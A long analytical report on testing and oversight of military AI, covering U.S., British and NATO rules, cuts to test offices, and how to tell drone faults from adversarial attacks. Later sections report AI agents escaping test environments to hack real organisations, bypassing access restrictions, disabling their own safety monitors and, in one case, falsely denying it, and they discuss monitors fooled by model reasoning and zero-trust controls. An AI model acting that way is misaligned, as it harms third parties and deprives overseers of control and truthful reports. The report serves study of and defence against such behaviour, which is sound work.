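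The headquarters agent falls outside the directive because it isn't a weapon, although its recommendations might influence far more strikes than a single drone would. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. A U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senator Schiff, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would write much of the directive into law for weapon systems that use AI to generate or recommend targets. It would also require these systems to show operators how good their input data are, which on a targeting display might include the age of each entry. But the bill applies only to weapon systems, so lawyers could argue over whether it covers an agent that only drafts recommendations.

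Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2024), covers military AI in general, so it would apply to the agent as well as the drone. It implements five ethical principles, one of which requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". Each system must perform within set limits, and the ministry must keep reviewing those limits as the system learns or moves to a new setting. JSP 936 also makes senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations and requires higher-level approval for the riskiest projects.

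NATO's 2021 AI strategy is much shorter, but its reliability principle is almost the same as the Pentagon's. Both call for testing a system for explicit, well-defined uses throughout its life. The strategy separately urges members to protect AI from manipulation, interference and sabotage, but leaves the details to them. The European Union's AI Act doesn't provide those details, because it excludes systems used only for military purposes.

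| Rule | Ordinary reliability | Hostile action | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic tests; failures unlikely and limited in their effects | Must work against adaptive adversaries and resist spoofing | Senior review, twice, for many autonomous weapons |
| JSP 936 | Performance within set limits, reviewed regularly | Must be demonstrably robust and secure | Rises with the level of risk |
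| NATO strategy | Testing within a defined use | Members should guard against manipulation and sabotage | Each member decides |

None of the three texts sets a number that a tester could check. The American text addresses enemies most explicitly, requiring evidence that a weapon works while someone is trying to defeat it. The British one covers more kinds of system. An assessor applying any of them still has to choose the failure rate, the threat model and the amount of red-team effort, and those choices largely determine whether the drone passes. Governments at a UN arms conference agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.

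### American practice in 2026

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy favours speed. It created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements on testing, contracting and hiring. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it. The strategy also requires the Pentagon to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry support much of the removal of old rules but think the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They note that it missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority projects and has made no statement about their status. In May it increased the number of approved suppliers of frontier models on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities.

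The June presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, continued in the same direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption. That captures the tone fairly, but the White House also made assurance one of the memorandum's four pillars. It ordered standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, by early October, and a plan for computing facilities that should include an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

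Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to it. They are partly right, because the memorandum doesn't specify who will test each new model. It does, however, assign the defense secretary, working through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to write test methods. Kane and Chaudhry also write that the memorandum requires deployment within a month, but its public text contains no such deadline. The 30-day rule comes from the January strategy.

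#### The test office

In fiscal 2024, Congress gave DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, $10.6 million to oversee more of the programmes on a fast track called the middle tier of acquisition. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), citing a GAO audit, reports that the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 such programmes by February 2026. The programmes cover weapons of all kinds, with and without AI. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth had ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. By that September it was back up to 45.

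The staff who assess individual programmes warned that the services could use the fast track to avoid testing that the law requires. They also reported gaps in their expertise in electronic warfare, which matters because jamming and spoofing are among the cheapest attacks on a drone. However, the office set up new units for cyber and space and staffed them faster than most of its other teams. Some programmes left its list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) asks Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of fast-track programmes.

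The audit identified a risk but found no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected defect. That is only mildly reassuring, because a smaller test office would also detect fewer defects.

#### Ten AI projects

GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Pentagon reported 378 AI uses in February 2026, so ten hand-picked projects cannot show how common either problem is.

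The answers about monitoring are more worrying than the ones about principles, because a project might have a good reliability requirement that nobody has matched to the official wording. But the drone's case is valid only while its conditions hold, and if nobody monitors the drone's outputs, nobody will notice when those conditions stop holding. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

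### Speed against assurance

In November 2025, Hegseth said the Pentagon would accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk to troops in battle, according to Defense News. His argument is worth taking seriously because troops can die while they wait for equipment such as drones to be approved, and test reports do not include those deaths. AI models also become obsolete in less time than major weapon programmes take to deliver. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) puts the average time for 79 such programmes to deliver their first usable capability at about 12 years, up from ten years for 82 programmes in 2019.

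An army can compare the lives lost by delaying a system with the lives that further testing would save. Suppose tanks kill four soldiers a month in one sector, and a new drone would prevent half of those deaths. Six more months of testing would then mean 12 more deaths. If the tests have a 20% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise kill 30 people, they would save six lives on average, and the army should field the drone now. If an enemy could trigger the same flaw on every drone at once and kill 100 people, the same tests would save 20 lives on average, and the army should wait.

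Nobody knows the 20% or the 100 in advance, so people on both sides can choose numbers that suit them. The calculation also treats all deaths alike, although waiting mostly endangers soldiers, while a flawed targeting system may kill civilians who had no part in the decision.

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) makes a stronger case for moving early. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, argues that a major war would remove many of the obstacles to military AI but might leave no time to take advantage of this. An army would still need factories, parts that don't come from China, new training and new tactics. This is a good reason to start building and practising now, but a weaker one for skipping tests. Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise testing rather than gut it, with more red-teaming and clear minimum requirements.

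Cutting tests may not save much time. According to GAO, programmes often start with unrealistic plans, then blame the delay on the tests that expose them. GAO accepts that the Pentagon's usual testing, which comes late and reacts to a finished design, does little to speed delivery. It wants testers involved from the start and repeated small tests during development.

Those who favour assurance also argue that untested systems fail the people they are meant to help. Kane and Chaudhry write that operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has documented, and then work around it. Gallego asked the defense secretary how he would protect US and allied troops if a new directive compressed testing. The prediction about distrust is plausible but incomplete, because users can also trust a system too much, as Central Command staff reportedly did with Maven. Without a record of when a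 system fails, some users will ignore good advice and others will follow bad advice, and the second error may do more damage.

The 30-day rule is easier to defend for some jobs than others. If a headquarters can run the new model on 100 past tasks a day and check every answer, it will have 3,000 results after 30 days. If none is a serious failure, that is enough to rule out a serious failure rate above one in 1,000. Keeping an old model also has risks, since attackers have had longer to study it. But 30 days is shorter than the six weeks in the drone's red-team example, and changing models every month would lose much of what the team learned.

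A programme can often field part of a system before the rest. It could send the drone out unarmed now, use it to point a better camera, and record every box it draws. At ten patrols a day, the unit would complete its 2,995 patrols under real conditions in about ten months, and soldiers would benefit from the drone in the meantime. If the record is clean, the programme could then add the munition. This works only if the model stays fixed for those ten months and somebody checks the recordings.

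### Is human error a fair yardstick?

Supporters of fast adoption often point out that people make terrible mistakes too. If the drone and its operator would hit fewer ambulances than an operator with an ordinary camera, refusing to field the drone because it isn't perfect would lead to more deaths. This is a correct reply to anyone who demands zero errors.

Testers should, however, compare operators who have the model's boxes with equally trained operators who don't, using the same video and time limit. The drone's model changes what the operator looks at but never replaces the operator. As in the cockpit experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people may miss things because they rely on the aid, so a model that beats the average soldier at labelling photographs might still make a team perform worse.

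Showing that operators make fewer serious errors with the model than without it takes more trials than people tend to expect. If operators alone make a serious error on 2% of scenes and operators with the model on 1%, testers need about 2,300 scenes per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, they need about 23,500 per group. Claims that a military system is better than people are seldom supported by this much evidence, and the few public figures don't all show that the system is better. In Manson's 2024 report, soldiers were clearly better than Maven at identifying tanks.

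An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors occur together. A thousand human operators make different mistakes, and after one of them hits an ambulance, the others hear about it. A thousand drones running the same model will misread an unfamiliar type of ambulance in the same way until someone sends an update. The drones could match the operators' error rate in a test and still make many more errors on their worst day. The number of targets also matters. If software halves the error rate per target but lets a staff approve ten times as many targets, the number of wrong strikes rises fivefold.

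Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a benchmark, which goes a little too far for ordinary conditions, where a well-measured human error rate is one of the few benchmarks that isn't arbitrary. If a system does worse than trained people at the same job, it needs some other advantage to justify its use. But doing better isn't enough, legally or otherwise. The UN mission on Minab asked whether planners had done everything feasible to verify the target, which they could fail to do even with a better record than their predecessors.

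The human error rate from an ordinary test is the wrong benchmark when an enemy is present, because some tricks, like the Marines' cardboard box, work on a model but not on a sentry. The testers would have to repeat the comparison with a red team free to use its best trick against operators with the model and its best trick against operators without it. A drone that halves operators' errors in the ordinary test could easily increase them when the red team attacks.

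## Telling a fault from an attack in operation

Suppose the patrol drone has been in service for two months when its operators notice three tanks on the video with no boxes around them. Farmers have just burned the stubble, so the fields are black. The unit installed a software update on Monday, and in August the enemy recovered a crashed drone. Any of these could explain the misses, and the screen looks the same in each case. The operators were also lucky that they could see the tanks themselves. If the tanks had been hard for a person to see, the operators would have noticed only an absence of detections, just as they would if the enemy had left.

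A skilled attacker wants the victim to blame the weather or the software and so change nothing. In the weapon tests GAO reviewed, one test team worked inside a system unnoticed for several weeks, and operators missed another team that was deliberately "noisy". Several systems logged the teams' activity, but nobody read the logs. Those tests ended in 2017, so practice may have improved.

Even governments can disagree for years about whether a system failed or was attacked. In December 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down almost intact in Iran, and no public evidence has settled why. US officials blamed a malfunction. Iran said its electronic-warfare unit had brought it down, and an Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the control link and faked the navigation signals.

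### What the checks can establish

The first check is to compare sensors that work in different ways. Suppose the drone also carries a thermal camera that shows three warm engines where the image model drew no boxes. The image model is wrong, but the thermal camera cannot show why. An enemy can defeat this check by deceiving both sensors, for example by covering the engines as well as the turrets, or by keeping the disagreement too small to raise an alarm.

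A monitor for unfamiliar inputs measures how much each frame differs from the model's training images. If developers set its threshold so that 5% of ordinary frames exceed it, a 30-frame-a-second camera will produce 1.5 false alarms a second, so the monitor should react only when a large share of frames exceed the threshold. Black fields would trigger it, and a patterned tarpaulin might too. An attacker who knows about the monitor can design a pattern that fools the model and also looks familiar to the monitor. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) this way.

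Technicians can then replay the drone's recorded video through its own computer. If the model misses the tanks again, the cause is still present in the recording or the drone. If it detects them, the cause was temporary. An intruder can defeat this test by editing the recording, unless the drone also saves it to write-once storage.

A program verifies the model file by computing a short code from its contents and comparing it with the code the developer signed. A change to any weight changes the code. But a failing memory chip can alter a weight too, so a mismatch does not prove that anyone tampered with the file. An intruder can avoid a mismatch by altering the weights in working memory after the check, or by making the checking program report a match. If the enemy poisoned the training data, the developer will have signed the poisoned model, so the codes will match.

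The last check is to run the recording through a clean copy of the model on a separate computer. This catches tampering on the drone, but a tarpaulin that fools the drone's model will also fool an identical copy. A copy from before the latest update helps only if the update introduced the problem.

Taken together, the checks locate a problem fairly well. The table assumes an attacker who has not tried to defeat them.

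| Where the problem lies | Innocent cause | Hostile cause | Unfamiliar-input alarm | Replay on the drone | Model file | Clean copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scene | Burned fields | Patterned tarpaulin | Yes | Misses tanks | Matches | Misses tanks |
| The stored model | Failing memory chip | Intruder's edit | No | Misses tanks | Does not match | Detects tanks |
| Something temporary | Overheated processor | Intruder who erased the boxes and left | No | Detects tanks | Matches | Detects tanks |

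In every row, the innocent and hostile causes produce the same results. To tell them apart, the unit needs evidence that someone interfered, such as a printed sheet in a ditch, a login nobody can account for, or a radio signal traced to a transmitter. That evidence often takes days to find. For systems that keep learning in use, DARPA lists a related research problem, which is to distinguish harmless distribution shift from data injected by an enemy.

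### How far one clue should move a commander

A commander who can't wait days has to work with probabilities. Suppose 10% of such drops in performance are hostile, and sensors disagree in 70% of attacks but only 20% of faults. (Many faults, such as a failing power supply, affect all the sensors, while an enemy often manages to deceive only one.) Out of 1,000 drops, 100 are attacks, and the sensors disagree in 70 of them. The other 900 are faults, and the sensors disagree in 180. The probability of an attack, given disagreement, is

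70 / (70 + 180) = 28%.

Disagreement between the sensors nearly triples the probability of an attack, but a fault is still much more likely. If the sensors agree, the probability of an attack falls to 30 / (30 + 720) = 4%.

The 10% is the least reliable figure because it has to come from earlier incidents that somebody diagnosed. If the unit has been dismissing half of all attacks as faults, the true share of attacks is 20%, and disagreement between the sensors raises the probability of an attack to 47%. The 70% can also fall if the enemy learns to deceive both sensors. If it falls to 20%, the same rate of disagreement as in faults, disagreement no longer helps distinguish an attack from a fault.

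Whether 28% is enough depends on the response. Let F be the harm done by responding to what turns out to be a fault, and M the harm a response would prevent if the attack is real. Responding makes sense when

p > F / (F + M),

where p is the probability of an attack. Changing the radio keys might cost an hour of flying and prevent 20 times as much harm, so the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. Shelling the farm where a jammer might be could do 50 times more harm if wrong than it would prevent if right, so the threshold is 50/51, or 98%. At 28%, the unit should change the keys and leave the farm alone.

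### The cost of each mistake

If operators dismiss an attack as a fault, the attack will continue. If they blame the black fields, the tarpaulins will hide tanks from the next patrol too, and the enemy will probably make more tarpaulins. Reinstalling the software, the usual repair, can make matters worse because it often wipes the traces of an intruder. Technicians should copy the drone's memory and logs before they reset anything.

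A fault taken for an attack can lead to retaliation against someone who did nothing. The crew of the Gettysburg fired on friendly jets in about a minute. The most alarming cases have come from nuclear early-warning systems, and Sagan's history of close calls describes two of them. On 9 November 1979, screens at the US-Canadian air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into the live system. Fighters took off before officers established that the radars and satellites had detected nothing. On 3 June 1980, the displays showed missiles again, in numbers that changed without pattern, and bomber crews started their engines. Engineers left the computer in the same configuration, and when the error came back three days later, they were able to trace it to a failed chip worth less than a dollar.

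On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm before ground radars could confirm this. He later said he had reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Investigators attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off clouds. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket and took it for a possible missile. Their equipment was working correctly, but they had not received the notice of the launch that Norway had sent to Russia.

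These cases are a biased sample because we can only study false alarms that did not start a nuclear war. Still, they show the value of a second source that does not pass through the same computer. The Americans could check with the radar sites directly. Staff who see only one merged display, with the software's conclusion already on it, might have no independent way to check that conclusion.

Puscas warns in *AI and International Security*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, that malfunctions in AI systems can lead to miscalculation and escalation between states. The risk is probably highest during a ceasefire, when each side expects the other to cheat and a drone that strays over the line because of a faulty sensor looks like a deliberate violation.

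### Fallback modes

The drone has to do something while people work out what happened. It has four main options:

| Fallback | If the cause is a fault | If the cause is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and land | Usually safe over friendly ground | May give the enemy an intact drone |
| Return to base | Works if navigation is sound | False signals may lead it somewhere else |
| Hand over to a person | Works if the person is ready | Jamming may cut the link, or the video may be false |
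| Continue with fewer functions | Keeps the useful parts working | Works if the drone stops relying on the part under attack |

Handing control to an operator is difficult because the drone keeps flying while the operator works out what is happening. If that takes ten seconds, a drone moving at 20 metres a second will have flown another 200 metres.

The best fallback is one that is acceptable to the unit whether the cause is a fault or an attack. For the missing boxes, the drone could switch off the image model and lock its munition but keep sending video. This protects people from both a faulty model and a manipulated one, and the operators can still look for tanks themselves. This fallback would be the wrong choice if the navigation had failed, because the drone might be filming the wrong valley.

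An enemy who knows the fallback can also trigger it on purpose, and could disarm the drone cheaply if one odd-looking tarpaulin beside the road locks the munition every morning. The unit should therefore record where and when each fallback happens, as well as why. Fallbacks caused by a fault in the drone would tend to happen wherever it flies, while those caused by an object beside the road would happen only near that object.

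### When the system itself is the culprit

With a language-model agent, a third explanation is possible. The agent may be pursuing its task in ways its operators did not want, with nothing broken and no enemy involved.

In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous system that took many thousands of actions over a weekend. The company did not know which model the system used, treated the intrusion as an attack and informed law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models, which had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a warning that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

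OpenAI had missed an early sign on 4 July, when the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Staff closed some of the security holes, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and within days the agents were back on the internet. Another team had seen some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the people handling the outage did not understand what it meant.

The victim, Hugging Face, tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. A military unit that plans to investigate incidents with AI should test beforehand that its model will process logs that contain attack commands.

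#### A diagnosis that changed

Anthropic then searched its records and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations during hacking tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models. The two victims Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

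In September Anthropic revised its first diagnosis, which had relied on the models' written reasoning. In that reasoning, the models often described the internet as simulated. Investigators restarted the most worrying run, by Claude Mythos 5, from recorded points and edited the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real barely changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way towards continuing its task and had been reckless about harm. The company regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said, and it could not find a single root cause in training. The model's reasoning had also misled one of Anthropic's newer monitors into treating the environment as a simulation.

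The same method could help diagnose the headquarters agent if it leaves the northern depot out of its summary. Investigators could rerun the task 20 times with the captured inventory and 20 times without it. If the depot is missing from 18 summaries in the first set and one in the second, something in the inventory caused the omission, though the reruns can't show whether anyone intended an attack. If the depot is missing just as often without the inventory, the cause is elsewhere, perhaps in another file or in the agent itself.

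Telling a fault from an attack depends on having the records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends specific information that developers and users should keep for investigators, and discusses how an agent's written reasoning can help identify a cause. That reasoning is useful evidence but, after Mythos 5, clearly not sufficient. Anthropic's investigators could also examine the model's internals for further clues, but military investigators would usually not have that access.

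#### Other cases in 2026

In June, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task got into non-public data on an Australian government Medicare portal (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) describes the government's anger that OpenAI took months to disclose the incident. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed further cases, including models that worked around access restrictions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

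That month OpenAI also reported that two agents doing routine coding work had weakened the systems that monitored them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and then interpreted ordinary instructions as permission not to. One falsely denied what it had done. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

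Australia is friendly to the United States, and the agent belonged to a company. If a military agent entered a rival's network in the same way, the rival would see an intrusion from a military source and doubt the explanation that nobody ordered it. Three months of silence would make that explanation even harder to believe. An armed force that wants to be believed will need to keep complete logs and be willing to share some of them quickly.

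### Treating the agent as untrusted

DARPA proposes that the controls around an agent follow a "zero-trust principle", which means assuming that the agent may not be trustworthy. The main reason is that, even without an enemy, an agent's learned goals may differ from what its operators intend, or unexpected behaviour may emerge during long, complicated tasks.

Software outside the agent limits what it can read, change and send. Checking every action would be too slow, so DARPA suggests research into schemes that require advance approval only for high-stakes actions. The headquarters agent could search its own folders freely, but a person would have to approve any change to a target list. Such a limit works the same way whether the agent has a bug, has read a planted instruction or has taken an unwanted shortcut, so it protects the staff before anyone knows the cause. It protects them less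 if the person approves every request without reading it.

### How far the evidence applies to military systems

This evidence has little bearing on the patrol drone's image model, which scores pictures and has no plan to pursue. It is more relevant to the headquarters agent, since armed forces use commercial models from the same companies. But there seems to be no public case of a military agent acting this way, and the most serious civilian cases happened under unusual conditions, in which developers had told the models to hack something and had switched off the safeguards included in released versions. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of about 141,000 test runs, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for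 Mythos 5.

The evidence is still worth considering, however. The two agents that weakened their monitoring were doing everyday programming. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), describes an assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while booking a class for its user. Military cyber units would give an agent the kind of instruction that preceded the worst cases, on networks where it is often unclear who is a permitted target and who is a bystander.

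The OpenAI case also suggests a test that any headquarters could run. The company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident. Agents seem most likely to break rules when they cannot succeed by following them. An assessor could ask the headquarters agent for a report stored only in a folder it has no permission to open, then check whether it responds that it lacks access or bypasses the restriction.
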